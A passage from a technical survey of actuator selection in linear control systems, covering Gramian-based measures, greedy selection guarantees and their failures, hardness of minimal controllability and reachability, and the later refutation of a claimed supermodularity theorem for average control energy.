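|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.018 | 0.055 | 0.037 |
| {2} | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| {1, 2} | 0.024 | 0.057 | 0.033 |

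Submodularity requires that actuator 3 add no more to {1, 2} than to {1} or to {2}. It adds slightly less to {1, 2} than to {1}, but about 30 times as much as it adds to {2}, so the measure is not submodular.

The second state does not influence the other two, so actuator 2 alone cannot control them. Adding actuator 3 makes the system controllable, but the first state responds so weakly that it still limits the measure. Once actuator 1 has removed that limit, the improvement actuator 3 makes in the other states begins to affect the measure.

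A simpler case works the same way. Let A = −½I with two states, and let the base actuators contribute the identity matrix to the Gramian, so that its smallest eigenvalue is 1. Adding a unit actuator along the first axis leaves this eigenvalue at 1, because the second axis is as hard to reach as before. Adding one along only the second axis also leaves it at 1, but adding both raises it to 2. Each actuator therefore raises the smallest eigenvalue only when the other is present, even though the system is controllable from the start.

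The 1978 theorem therefore gives no guarantee for greedy selection on the worst-case measure, though greedy selection can still work tolerably. In the comparison on 10,000 random systems described earlier, Summers and colleagues also ran it directly on the smallest eigenvalue. On average, the resulting sets had a slightly lower smallest eigenvalue than the sets from greedy selection on the average control energy. A plausible reason is that when two directions are about equally hard to control, no single actuator raises the smallest eigenvalue by much, so the greedy rule has little basis for choosing between actuators.

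### What the guarantee means for a logarithm

The 63 percent guarantee applies to the logarithm of the determinant, so the determinant itself can fall further short of its best value. Suppose the best choice of actuators would raise log det W by 10, which multiplies the determinant by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Greedy selection must raise log det W by at least 6.32, which multiplies the determinant by about 556. The resulting determinant could therefore be about 40 times smaller than the best one.

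How bad that is depends on the number of states. The reachable volume varies with the square root of the determinant, so it could be 6.3 times smaller. In a system with 25 states, each axis of that volume would be only about 7 percent shorter if all of them shrank equally. But the guarantee also allows the whole loss to fall on one axis, in which case the states along it would take 40 times as much energy to reach.

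Without base actuators, the log determinant starts at minus infinity, so the guarantee gives no useful bound. Cortesi and colleagues therefore run greedy selection in two stages. They first maximize the rank of the Gramian, breaking ties with a measure restricted to the reachable space, such as the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. Once the system is controllable, they switch to the log determinant for the remaining choices. The guarantee for the log determinant then covers only the second stage, and compares the result with the best additions to the set chosen in the first. They also point out that greedy selection may use up all k choices without making the system controllable, even if some set of k actuators would.

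Another remedy is to change the score. Dutta and colleagues use ½ log det(I + W), which is zero when there are no actuators and finite for every set. This is equivalent to assuming base actuators that contribute the identity matrix. However, the score barely changes when a direction that is very hard to reach becomes easier to reach. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of W rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, which cuts the energy for the hardest direction from 10,000 to 100. The plain log determinant rises by 4.6, while log det(I + W) rises by only 0.01.

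Replacing I with a much smaller multiple εI makes the score sensitive to such directions again, but weakens the guarantee about them. As ε shrinks, each newly reachable dimension adds about log(1/ε) to the score, which eventually outweighs all other contributions. The guarantee is then little stronger than the one for the rank. With 25 states, greedy selection could miss nine dimensions entirely and still satisfy the guarantee.

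Kazma and Taha avoid the infinite values in another way. They compute one Gramian with every node in use, and score a set of nodes by the determinant of the rows and columns that belong to it. This score is finite for every set as long as the full Gramian is invertible, and they recover the greedy guarantee for it. They distinguish it from the Gramian of the selected nodes. For actuators, the score measures how freely the selected states can move when every node has an actuator, which may differ a good deal from what actuators at those nodes alone can do. The guarantee also requires a score that never falls as nodes are added, but Dutta and colleagues note that the entropy of a set of Gaussian variables, which depends on the same kind of determinant, can fall when a variable joins the set.

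### Tests on random systems

Summers and colleagues also tested greedy selection on systems small enough to check every possible choice. They generated a random stable system with 25 states, allowed an actuator at any state, and computed the log determinant for all 480,700 sets of seven actuators. The greedy set reached about 99 percent of the best score and scored higher than 99.93 percent of all the sets. On 500 more random systems, the greedy set always scored higher than at least 99.5 percent of the alternatives.

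The 1978 bound does not help explain this success. As Summers and colleagues observe, every set of seven actuators scored more than 63 percent of the optimum, so seven picked at random would also have met the bound.

The percentage of the optimum is a somewhat unreliable measure because it depends on the units in which the states are measured. In the version of this test that Cortesi and colleagues report, greedy selection reached 98 percent of the best log determinant but only 68.1 percent of the best reachable volume. That volume ratio corresponds to a difference of 0.77 between the two log determinants, which is 2 percent of a best score of about 38. Expressing every state in a unit one tenth as large would leave the system unchanged but add 115 to the log determinant of every set, so the same two scores would differ by only about 0.5 percent.

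The share of alternative sets that greedy selection beats and the ratio of its volume to the largest attainable volume are both independent of units. Greedy selection beat nearly all the alternatives, but its volume was almost a third smaller than the largest attainable. Cortesi and colleagues also note that the few sets that scored better than the greedy one were significantly better in volume.

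It is harder to say how far these results apply to real networks, because the test systems were random stable models from a standard Matlab routine. The routine does not reproduce the structure of a power grid or a road network, and with hundreds of candidates it is impossible to check every set of actuators.

### The European grid

The larger demonstration was the choice of ten actuators from 2,701 possible high-voltage direct-current links in the simplified European power grid. Each link joins two of the grid's nodes, or buses, and can inject current quickly at both ends, which lets an operator damp the frequency swings that follow a disturbance. Each of the 74 buses has a generator and a load. The state consists of the rotor angle and frequency of every generator, so it has 148 entries.

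Each link acts on the generators through three inputs rather than one, but the proofs still hold because a link's Gramian is the sum of the Gramians of its three inputs. Adding a link also slightly changes the matrix A, which is a more serious complication because Gramians add only if all the actuators share the same A. Cortesi and colleagues found that the matrices for the different links differed by less than 1 percent in Frobenius norm, and used one of them throughout.

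Choosing by the trace gave a few long links running diagonally across the map, then a cluster in the southeast, where the grid is sparsely connected. The researchers took the cluster as a sign that new connections in that region would improve control, but also as a sign of a weakness in the trace measure, which can concentrate actuators in a few directions that are already easy to control. This is the same problem as the near-duplicates in the two-state example, but in a more realistic model.

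Greedy selection on the log determinant, with the rank stage first, spread the links more evenly. These links were generally longer, and no two shared a bus. Both sets of links lined up with swings that die out slowly on their own, but each set covered different swings.

The clustering depended on the weights as well as the choice of measure. When Summers and Lygeros gave weight only to the generators' frequencies and ignored the rotor angles, the ten best links by the trace also spread out across the map. A designer who dislikes the links that rank highest by the trace may therefore want to reconsider the weights before giving up the measure.

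The study illustrates the theory and is not a construction plan. The model describes the grid at one midday moment and is linear, so it is of little use for studying large disturbances. It leaves out politics, geography and cost. An operator would want to know how much better the grid would withstand a fault with one set of links than with the other, and the maps don't show this.

The log determinant favoured long links, which are usually expensive. If candidates have different prices and the designer has a fixed budget, plain greedy selection can do arbitrarily badly, as Dutta and colleagues explain, because one expensive item can use up the budget. Choosing by gain per unit of cost can also do badly. Suppose the budget is 100, one item costs 1 and gains 2, and another costs 100 and gains 100. The ratio rule selects the first item, which leaves too little money for the second.

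Returning the better of the ratio rule's set and the best single item guarantees about 32 percent of the possible gain. Running the ratio rule from every starting set of up to three items that fits the budget restores the full 63 percent guarantee, but the number of evaluations grows with the fifth power of the number of candidates. For 2,701 links, that is on the order of 10¹⁷ evaluations, so a planner would have to accept a weaker guarantee.

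### Faster greedy selection

Plain greedy selection recomputes the gain of every remaining candidate in every round. For a submodular score, most of this work is unnecessary. A candidate's gain never increases as the set grows, so its gain from an earlier round is an upper bound on its current gain.

*Lazy greedy selection*, which Michel Minoux published in 1978, uses this. It keeps the candidates in a list sorted by their most recently computed gains. In each round, it recomputes the gain of the top candidate. If the new value is at least as large as the next one on the list, it selects the top candidate and the round ends. Otherwise, it moves that candidate down to its new place and repeats the check with the new top candidate.

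In the two-state example with base actuators, the method selects b₁ in the first round. The list then holds b₂ with a gain of 2.24 and b₃ with a gain of 0.69. The recomputed gain of b₂ is only 0.62, so b₂ drops below b₃. The recomputed gain of b₃ is still 0.69, so the method selects b₃. If the list had held a hundred more candidates with old gains below 0.69, the method would not have needed to recompute any of their gains.

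Dutta and colleagues note that lazy greedy selection returns the same set as plain greedy selection if both break ties the same way. In the worst case it needs just as many evaluations, but in practice it often needs orders of magnitude fewer. The lazy method relies on submodularity. With the smallest eigenvalue as the score, a gain computed in an earlier round can be far below the current gain, as it was for actuator 3 in the counterexample, so the method could pass over the best candidate without rechecking it.

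*Stochastic greedy selection*, a method from 2015, evaluates only a random sample of the candidates in each round. With M candidates and k choices, the sample has (M/k) log(1/ε) members, so the total number of evaluations is about M log(1/ε) regardless of k. The guarantee falls by ε and holds only on average over the random samples. For ten links on the European grid, setting ε = 0.01 reduces the number of evaluations from 26,965 to about 12,400, with a guarantee of 62 percent. For a hundred links, the stochastic version would still need about 12,400 evaluations, while plain greedy selection would need about 265,000.

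Evaluating each candidate requires solving a Lyapunov equation, and the designer can solve these equations in parallel. The standard method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, and Sato and Terasaki (2022), in *Controllability scores for selecting control nodes of large-scale network systems*, consider it impractical above about 1,000 states. For larger systems, approximate methods exploit the fact that each candidate adds only one column to the input matrix, though their accuracy depends on A.

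These methods often produce a Gramian of the form VV', where V has only a few columns. The gain in the log determinant is then log det(I + V'W⁻¹V), which extends the single-vector formula above. If V has five columns, each evaluation needs the determinant of a 5-by-5 matrix, even in a network with thousands of states.

### Ranking single nodes

The Gramian also provides centrality measures, which rank the nodes of a network by importance. Most centrality measures, such as a node's number of links, use only the wiring diagram. Summers and Lygeros proposed tr(W_i) as the *control energy centrality* of node i, where W_i is the Gramian with an actuator at that node alone. With Cortesi, they added two more versions, one based on the average control energy and the other on the volume of reachable states. An actuator at a single node often cannot reach the whole state space, so both of these versions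 leave out the directions it cannot reach.

The term "average controllability" refers to different quantities in different papers. Summers and colleagues call tr(W_i) the average controllability centrality. *Control of Dynamics in Brain Networks* (2017), a review of work that treats brain regions as possible actuators, formally defines average controllability as tr(W⁻¹), the average input energy over all target states. It describes tr(W) separately, as the energy of the network's response to an impulse. As the near-duplicates show, the two quantities can rank the same candidates in opposite orders.

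Leaving out unreachable directions causes a deeper problem, because a node that reaches more directions can get a lower score. Suppose one node reaches a single direction, with an eigenvalue of 1, and another reaches that direction equally well and also a second direction, with an eigenvalue of 0.001. The volume-based centrality, which is the logarithm of the product of the nonzero eigenvalues, is 0 for the first node and −6.9 for the second.

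Sato and Terasaki saw this happen in a network of ten nodes. Node 7 had links to more nodes than any other and could reach nine dimensions, some of them only barely. Its volume-based centrality was the lowest, at −100.4. The highest, 1.03, belonged to a node that influenced only one other node. The three nodes with the highest centrality based on average control energy influenced no other nodes. *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* (2025) also describes both measures as inherently limited.

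The two-stage greedy method uses the same restricted measures to break ties, but it compares only sets with equal rank, so it never penalizes an actuator for reaching an extra dimension. The centralities can, because they compare nodes with different ranks. They also score each node as if it were the only actuator. This suits the trace, where the actuators' contributions add, but for the other measures a node's value depends on which actuators are already in place.

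## 2014 to 2026: how few actuators are enough, and how hard it is to find them

A designer can also fix the goal and look for the fewest actuators that meet it. The goal might be full controllability, controllability within an energy limit, or only the ability to reach one particular state. Although reaching one state is the least demanding goal, finding the fewest actuators for it is by far the hardest of these problems, even when an approximate answer is acceptable.

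### Touching every eigenvector

In *Minimal Controllability Problems*, Olshevsky (2013) looked for the smallest set of states that an input must act on directly to make a system with a known matrix A controllable. Any state can be chosen.

The answer depends on the left eigenvectors of A, which are the vectors v with v'A = λv'. Multiplying dx/dt = Ax + Bu by v' gives

d(v'x)/dt = λ v'x + v'Bu

The combination v'x evolves by itself except for the term v'Bu. If v'B = 0, no input can influence this combination, and the system is not controllable. Conversely, by the classical Popov–Belevitch–Hautus test, the system is controllable if no left eigenvector has v'B = 0.

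When the eigenvalues of A are distinct, there are exactly n left eigenvectors, apart from scaling. An actuator at a single state influences v'x only if v has a nonzero entry at that state. The states where v is nonzero are the *support* of v, so controllability requires choosing at least one state from the support of every left eigenvector. Finding the fewest such states is a *hitting-set* problem, in which one looks for the smallest set that shares an element with each set in a given collection.

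An example from Pequito, Ramos and colleagues (2014), in *The Robust Minimal Controllability Problem*, shows how this works. With their matrix transposed, so that the vectors they list are left eigenvectors, it is

A = [4, −1, 1; −2, 3, −1; 2, 1, 5]

The left eigenvectors are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), with eigenvalues 2, 4 and 6. An actuator at the first state misses (0, 1, 1). The second and third equations confirm this, since they add up to d(x₂ + x₃)/dt = 4(x₂ + x₃), which does not contain the input. An actuator at either of the other states also misses one eigenvector. Actuators at any two states reach all three eigenvectors, so the system needs two actuators.

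The two states can share one signal if its effects do not cancel. The input column b = (1, 1, 0) makes the system controllable, but b = (1, −1, 0) does not, because it is perpendicular to the first eigenvector. Almost any other choice of strengths avoids this cancellation. Olshevsky proved that, for distinct eigenvalues, the smallest number of states that must receive input for controllability is the same whether they share a signal or each have their own.

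### Greedy selection is about as good as possible

At each step, Olshevsky's method adds the state that most increases the rank. Suppose some set of k states is enough. Because the rank has diminishing returns, the argument behind the 1978 guarantee applies, and each step closes at least 1/k of the gap between the current rank and n. After about k log n steps the gap is less than one, and since it is a whole number, it must be zero.

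Greedy selection therefore needs at most about log n times as many actuators as the best set. For small k, the bound can be calculated exactly. If two actuators could control a system with 100 states, the gap would fall from 100 to at most 50, 25, 12, 6, 3, 1 and then 0 with each actuator added, so greedy selection would need at most seven.

Olshevsky also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can do much better. For some constant c > 0, none can guarantee a set within a factor of c log n of the smallest. The general hitting-set problem was already known to have this limit, but the hitting-set problems that arise from a matrix's eigenvectors might have been easier, because those eigenvectors are linearly independent. Olshevsky therefore had to show that every hitting-set problem can be encoded as a controllability problem.

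The construction starts from any collection of sets and builds a system with one state for each element, one private state for each set, and one extra state. Its left eigenvectors are as follows:

- For each set, a vector that is nonzero at the set's elements and at its private state.
- For each element, a vector that is nonzero at that element and at the extra state.
- One vector that is nonzero only at the extra state.

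Olshevsky picks the sizes of the entries so that these vectors are independent, then computes the matrix A that has them as left eigenvectors. The extra state must have an actuator, which also touches the elements' vectors. An actuator at a private state touches only one set's vector, so a designer loses nothing by moving it to one of that set's elements. Placing the remaining actuators is then the original hitting-set problem. For the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, the smallest hitting set has two elements, so the eight-state system needs three actuators.

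Worst cases like these seem to be rare among random networks. Olshevsky ran greedy selection on 10,000 random directed graphs with up to 100 nodes, after discarding graphs with nearly equal eigenvalues. One node was enough in 9,990 of them and two in the other 10. Olshevsky had no theoretical explanation, but a likely one is that the eigenvectors of a random matrix rarely contain zeros, so almost any node has a nonzero entry in all of them.

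With as few as 20 nodes, Matlab's rank calculation often gave meaningless results because the matrix in Kalman's test was close to losing rank. Olshevsky had to count eigenvectors instead. A node's entry in an eigenvector can be nonzero but too small for an actuator at that node to control the corresponding mode in practice.

Pequito and colleagues give an example of a five-state system that needs actuators at three states. After they changed the nonzero entries of its matrix at random by at most 10⁻¹⁰, actuators at two states were enough. The eigenvector that had been zero at both of those states now has entries of around 10⁻¹⁰ there. The energy needed to move the corresponding combination of states is inversely proportional to the square of such an entry, so, other things equal, it is about 10²⁰ times what it would be with an entry of 1.

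### Adding a limit on energy

Tzoumas, Rahimian and colleagues (2015), in *Minimal Actuator Placement with Optimal Control Constraints*, show how much a second actuator can help. Their example is a chain of five nodes, each of which decays and pushes the next. An actuator at node 1 makes the chain controllable, so one actuator is enough by Olshevsky's criterion. The table gives the energy needed to move all five nodes equally, by a total distance of one, within one unit of time.

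| Actuators at | Energy |
|---|---|
| Node 1 | 5,248,600 |
| Nodes 1 and 2 | 20,860 |
| Nodes 1 and 3 | 160 |
| Nodes 1 and 4 | 159 |
| Nodes 1 and 5 | 21,086 |

In *Minimal Actuator Placement with Bounds on Control Effort*, Tzoumas, Rahimian and colleagues (2014) look for the fewest actuators that satisfy an energy constraint. They require log det(W⁻¹) to be at most E, which sets a minimum for the reachable volume. They also drop the assumption of base actuators, so the method has to choose every actuator.

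Adding a small multiple of the identity, εI, to the Gramian keeps the score finite from the start. When ε is very small, adding a new controllable dimension improves the score more than anything else. That was a drawback when the number of actuators was fixed, but it is useful here because it forces the method to make the system controllable.

To see why, scale all the Gramians by a common factor so that the largest eigenvalue is ½ when every actuator is in use, and adjust E to match. The score to bring down is then

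s = log det (W + εI)⁻¹ = Σ log(1/(λ_i + ε))

where λ_i are the eigenvalues of W. If ε is less than ½, every term is positive. A direction that the actuators cannot reach has λ_i = 0 and contributes log(1/ε). If ε is also less than e^(−E), this one term is already greater than E. So any set of actuators that meets the limit must reach every direction, although controllability was never a separate requirement.

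The score s is supermodular, by the same proof as for the log determinant. Greedy selection can therefore start from the empty set and stop as soon as s is at most E. The number of actuators it uses is at most the smallest possible number multiplied by

1 + log[(n log(1/ε) − s_all)/(E − s_all)]

where s_all is the score with every actuator in use. Take 100 states, s_all = 100 and ε = e^(−E). If the limit E is 150, the factor is 6.7. If the limit is 101, which even the full set of actuators barely meets, the factor is 10.2. In general it is of order log n, provided that the limit is not too close to s_all and does not grow faster than some power of n. Full controllability is the special case of a very loose limit, so Olshevsky's result implies that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better order than this.

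The method's weakness is that ε may have to be extremely small. After the scaling, each eigenvalue is at most ½ and contributes at least 0.69 to s_all. With 100 states, E must be at least 69, which puts ε below 10⁻³⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding such an ε to an entry of normal size has no effect. The condition on ε is stricter than necessary because it ignores what the reachable directions contribute to s, but anyone who implements the method still has to take care over precision. The method applies the limit to the Gramian with εI added, so Tzoumas and colleagues search for an ε small enough that the true Gramian comes within a chosen tolerance of the limit.

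Brain networks suggest how many actuators low-energy control might require outside such examples. Ballotta and colleagues describe work by Alizadeh Darbandi and co-authors (2024) on maps of the links between 90 brain regions. Once isolated regions were removed, every network was structurally controllable from any single region, but the energy needed for control varied by orders of magnitude with the choice of region. It was lowest for certain hubs from which no region was more than three links away, and far higher for regions of the auditory and visual cortex, from which the farthest region was five links away.

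Adding more hubs shortened these distances inefficiently, because the hubs mostly link to one another. Driving about a tenth of the regions, a mixture of hubs and less connected ones, was enough to put every other region one link from an input. The energy needed was then comparable to that of driving all 90.

### Reaching a single target

The five-node chain also shows why a designer might not want full controllability. Suppose that only node 4 has to move. This takes about 15 million units of energy with an actuator at node 1, and about 6.3 with actuators at nodes 1 and 4. An actuator at node 4 alone would take practically the same energy as the pair. Node 1 is included only so that every other state can be reached as well.

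In *Minimal Reachability Problems*, Tzoumas, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2015) dropped the requirement that the system be fully controllable and looked for the fewest actuators that can move it from one given state to another. This can take far fewer actuators than full control. *Minimal Reachability is Hard To Approximate* (Jadbabaie, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hub whose rate of change is the sum of the values of n − 1 other nodes, which have no dynamics of their own. Controlling this system fully takes n − 1 actuators, but moving only the hub takes one.

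Tzoumas and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard and proposed a greedy method, with a guarantee of order log n for getting close to the target. The guarantee relied on a lemma by Maxim Sviridenko, Jan Vondrák and Justin Ward that the squared distance from a target to the space spanned by a set of vectors has diminishing returns as the set grows. Tzoumas and the same colleagues, working with Olshevsky, later found that the lemma is false. Two papers on placing control in power grids had also relied on the lemma.

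The near-duplicate actuators in the earlier two-state example show what goes wrong. The target is (0, 1), and the vectors are b₁ = (3, 0) and b₂ = (2.9, 0.1).

| Vectors in use | Squared distance to the target |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| b₁ | 1 |
| b₂ | 0.9988 |
| b₁ and b₂ | 0 |

Adding b₁ alone does not reduce the distance to the target, because b₁ is perpendicular to it. Once b₂ is present, adding b₁ removes almost all of the remaining distance, because b₁ can cancel the unwanted part of b₂. Jadbabaie and colleagues' own counterexample, with three vectors in three dimensions, works the same way.

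With a single target, an actuator's value can depend entirely on which other actuators are in the set. Full controllability does not have this problem when the eigenvalues are distinct and each actuator has its own signal. Each actuator then touches the same eigenvectors whatever else is in the set, so progress can be measured by counting the eigenvectors that remain.

A better score would not fix the greedy method, because the problem itself is hard to approximate. Actuating every state always works, and since the best set contains at least one actuator, this uses at most n times as many as necessary, a factor that can be written as 2^(log n) with the logarithm in base 2. Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that, under an assumption discussed below, no fast method can guarantee a factor of order 2^((log n)^(1−δ)), for any δ between 0 and 1. With a million states and δ = 0.1, this is about 28,000,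 ignoring constants. The corresponding figure for full controllability is the natural logarithm of n, or about 14. Their result holds even if the system may miss the target by some margin.

The proof starts from *variable selection*, the statistical problem of finding the fewest columns of a matrix U that combine to produce a given vector, here a vector of ones. Dean Foster, Howard Karloff and Justin Thaler had shown in 2015 that this problem is very hard to approximate. Jadbabaie and colleagues turn it into a control problem by building a system with a lower state for each column of U and an upper state for each row. Each lower state drives the upper states according to the entries in its column, and there are no other interactions. The target has every upper state at one and every lower state at zero. An actuator at a lower state makes that state's column of U available.

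In this version, a designer could ignore U and put actuators directly on the upper states. To prevent this, they stack many copies of the upper states, all driven by the same lower states, and require every copy to reach a vector of ones. If there are more copies than actuators, at least one copy has no actuator of its own. Its ones must come from columns of U, so the designer needs at least as many actuators as the variable-selection problem needs columns. A method that found nearly the fewest actuators would therefore also find nearly the fewest columns, which Foster and his co-authors had ruled out.

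### The assumption behind the hardness result

The result for a single target depends on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that no randomized algorithm can solve every problem in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check) in quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial time means at most 2^((log n)^c) steps for some constant c, which can exceed any polynomial but is far less than an exponential.

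In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, takes exponential time. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of the problem's size n.

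Such an algorithm can still be much slower than a quasi-polynomial one. For example, a method that takes 2^(n/log n) steps would refute the hypothesis, but for n = 1,000,000 its exponent is about 50,000, compared with about 400 for a quasi-polynomial method that takes 2^((log n)²) steps. So the refutation does not by itself undermine the result of Jadbabaie and colleagues. A quasi-polynomial algorithm for 3-SAT would, and the events of October are a reason to be less confident that none exists. Olshevsky's limit for full controllability is more secure because it requires only P ≠ NP, which is unproved but which most researchers believe.

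Jadbabaie and colleagues point out that, even under the assumption, their proof does not rule out a fast method with a factor of √n, which would be 1,000 for a system with a million states. They knew of no method with a better worst-case guarantee than actuating everything.

### Faulty actuators

If a set has no spare actuators, losing any one makes the system uncontrollable. Pequito and colleagues asked how many actuators a system needs to remain controllable when any s of them fail. If the eigenvalues are distinct and each actuator drives one state, the eigenvector test requires at least s + 1 actuators for each left eigenvector, all driving states where that eigenvector is nonzero, so that one remains after the failures. Finding the smallest such set is a *set multicover* problem, in which each item must be covered several times, and greedy selection again comes within a factor of order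 log n of the minimum.

Duplicating the smallest set protects against any single failure but can use more actuators than necessary. In the three-state example, two actuators are enough if none fails, so duplicating them takes four. But three actuators, one at each state, are enough to withstand any single failure, because any two states touch all the eigenvectors. Withstanding any two failures takes five actuators, with two each at two of the states and one at the third, while three copies of the smallest set would use six.

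### Choosing from a fixed list

In all these results, the designer can put an actuator at any state. In practice, the designer often has to choose from a fixed list of devices, each of which may act on several states at once. Ballotta and Joseph studied this case in *Minimal Actuator Selection for Linear Time Invariant Systems* (January 2026). They also allowed repeated eigenvalues, which complicate the eigenvector test. If an eigenvalue has g independent left eigenvectors, every nonzero linear combination of them is also a left eigenvector, and it takes at least g actuators to touch them all.

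Ballotta and Joseph turned the problem into an integer linear program, which good commercial solvers can handle. For each eigenvalue, they list every group of g actuators that can control the part of the system associated with that eigenvalue. Solving the program gives the smallest set of actuators that contains at least one complete group for each eigenvalue. The lists stay manageable if g is small.

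The lists become unnecessary if any g of the actuators that affect an eigenvalue are independent in their effect on it. The selection then only needs to include at least g of these actuators for each eigenvalue, which makes the problem a set multicover. To tolerate f failures, it needs at least g + f. The earlier two-state example satisfies the condition because its only eigenvalue has g = 2 and no two of its three candidates are parallel, so any pair is enough, even the near-duplicates.

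In tests on random networks, undirected networks nearly always met the independence condition, while directed ones met it reliably only when they were densely connected. Ballotta and Joseph also compared greedy selection with the integer program on undirected networks, using actuators that each acted on one or two states. For networks of up to 50 states, greedy selection used up to three times as many actuators as the exact solution. In larger networks, both methods selected a single actuator. The solver's running time grew much faster than that of greedy selection but stayed practical at the sizes they tested. A designer who has to choose the actuators only once, before building the system, can often accept the longer running time of the exact method.

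## 2016 to 2019: a false theorem and the weaker guarantees that replaced it

In September 2016 Alex Olshevsky showed that the average control energy, tr(W⁻¹), is not supermodular, meaning that an added actuator does not always save less energy when more actuators are already in place. Cortesi and colleagues had stated the opposite in March 2014, and Summers and colleagues had repeated the claim as Theorem 5 of their paper. The claim seemed to give designers who minimized tr(W⁻¹) the same guarantee as those who maximized the log determinant. The guarantees that replaced this one are much weaker, although greedy selection still does well in most tests.

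### The faulty step

The proof copies the one for the log determinant. It follows the same path W(t) = W_S + tD from the smaller Gramian to the larger, where D = W_T − W_S. The energy saved by adding actuator a is

g(t) = tr(W(t)⁻¹) − tr((W(t) + W_a)⁻¹)

The claim would follow if g never increased. The derivative of X⁻¹ is −X⁻¹(dX/dt)X⁻¹, and a trace stays the same when the first factor of a product moves to the end. Hence

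g'(t) = tr(ND), where N = (W(t) + W_a)⁻² − W(t)⁻²

N contained plain inverses in the proof for the log determinant, but here it contains their squares. Let U = (W(t) + W_a)⁻¹ and V = W(t)⁻¹. An added actuator never raises the energy needed to reach a state, so U ≤ V, meaning that V − U is positive semidefinite. The proof of Theorem 5 needs U² ≤ V² and assumes it without justification.

For positive numbers, squaring preserves order. For matrices it may not, as Olshevsky (2016), in *On (Non)Supermodularity of Average Control Energy*, shows with the pair

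U = [10, 6; 6, 10], V = [80, 0; 0, 11]

The difference V − U is [70, −6; −6, 1]. Its diagonal entries are positive and its determinant is 34, so U ≤ V. But V² − U² is [6264, −120; −120, −15], which is not positive semidefinite because it has a negative diagonal entry.

Olshevsky explains the failure with ellipses. Each matrix M defines an ellipse of points x with x'M⁻¹x ≤ 1, whose semi-axes are the square roots of M's eigenvalues. U ≤ V means that U's ellipse lies inside V's. U's ellipse has semi-axes 4 and 2, is tilted by 45 degrees, and reaches a height of 3.16, just below the top of V's ellipse at 3.32. Squaring a matrix squares each semi-axis, so U's become 16 and 4. The long axis quadruples while the short one only doubles, and the tilted ellipse now reaches a height of 11.66, above the top of V's at 11.

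Squaring would preserve the order if the two ellipses had the same axes. The axes are the same when the states do not interact and each actuator drives only one of them, so the claim about tr(W⁻¹) is true in that case. Powers between 0 and 1 always preserve the order of two positive semidefinite matrices, but any power above 1 can fail to.

### Two actuators that cancel each other's side effects

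A faulty proof can still have a true conclusion, so the claim needed a counterexample. A simple one shows what the intuition about diminishing returns leaves out. Let A = −½I with two states, so that the Gramian is the sum of bb' over the actuators. The base actuators are (1, 0) and (0, 10), which makes the second state much cheaper to move than the first. There are three candidates:

a = (10, 1000), b = (10, −1000), c = (0.5, 0)

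| Actuators added | tr(W⁻¹) | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.010 | |
| a | 0.990 | 0.020 |
| b | 0.990 | 0.020 |
| c | 0.810 | 0.200 |
| c and a | 0.794 | 0.216 |
| a and b | 0.005 | 1.005 |

Almost all of the energy goes into moving the first state. Actuator a pushes that state strongly, but it pushes the second state a hundred times harder, and the base actuators have to counteract that second push. Actuator b has the same side effect in the opposite direction. When both are in place, a controller can drive them equally so that the side effects cancel. Adding b therefore saves 0.020 of energy without a and 0.985 with a already present.

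The 63 percent guarantee also fails in this example. With a budget of two, greedy selection picks c first and then a or b, and this pair achieves 22 percent of the best pair's saving. Weakening c to (0.2, 0) lowers that share to 6 percent, because greedy selection still picks c first.

The log determinant is submodular, so it has diminishing returns here. Adding actuator b multiplies the determinant by 10,101 when only the base actuators are present, and by 398 when actuator a is present too.

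### The published counterexamples

Olshevsky worked backwards from the faulty line of the proof. If the actuators already in place have the Gramian V⁻¹ and the new ones have U⁻¹ − V⁻¹, then the two inverses in the proof are V and U. The direction in which V² − U² is negative then shows which other actuators to add first to make the new ones more useful. After scaling and rounding, this gave a system with A = −½I and five actuators. The table shows the effect of adding actuators 3 and 4 together.

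| Actuators already in place | tr(W⁻¹) before | tr(W⁻¹) after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.004557 | 0.001109 | 0.003449 |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 0.004080 | 0.000571 | 0.003509 |

Adding the same two actuators to the larger set gives a reduction in tr(W⁻¹) that is about 1.7 percent greater. If tr(W⁻¹) were supermodular, adding them one at a time would show that the reduction is no greater for the larger set, so the claim is false. The violation comes from actuator 3, which by itself reduces tr(W⁻¹) by 0.003401 when added to the smaller set and by 0.003505 when added to the larger. Actuator 4 does have diminishing returns. Olshevsky calculated the reductions as exact fractions, so the result does not depend on rounding or software.

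Theorem 5 assumed that every set of actuators makes the system controllable, but no single actuator does so when A = −½I. Olshevsky therefore added a small interaction between the two states. Any single actuator then makes the system controllable, and the savings barely change if the interaction is weak enough.

The claim also fails when each actuator drives exactly one state, as in many network models. Olshevsky showed this with a symmetric system of six states, built by embedding the first example in a larger space and rotating the coordinates. Two directions decay so fast that moving the system along them accounts for nearly all of the energy, and in those directions the system behaves like the first example. Adding two actuators reduces the energy by about 250,000 when starting from the smaller set and by about 252,000 when starting from the larger.

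Summers and colleagues found the error themselves and learned of Olshevsky's result around the time they submitted their correction. Their counterexample has five states, each with its own possible actuator.

| Actuators in use | tr(W⁻¹) |
|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 515 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 388 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 420 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 226 |

Supermodularity requires the energies of two sets to add up to no more than the energies of their union and intersection. Here 388 + 420 exceeds 226 + 515 by 67. Equivalently, actuator 2 saves 127 when added to actuators 3 and 5, but 194 if actuator 4 is also present. This violation is far larger than Olshevsky's. The correction describes the counterexample as strong numerical evidence, since the result relies on the accuracy of Matlab or NumPy, and adds that other numerical counterexamples are not hard to generate.

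### How far the error spread

The original paper had pointed out that nearly identical proofs worked for other network design problems, and the error went with them. The correction names three affected papers:

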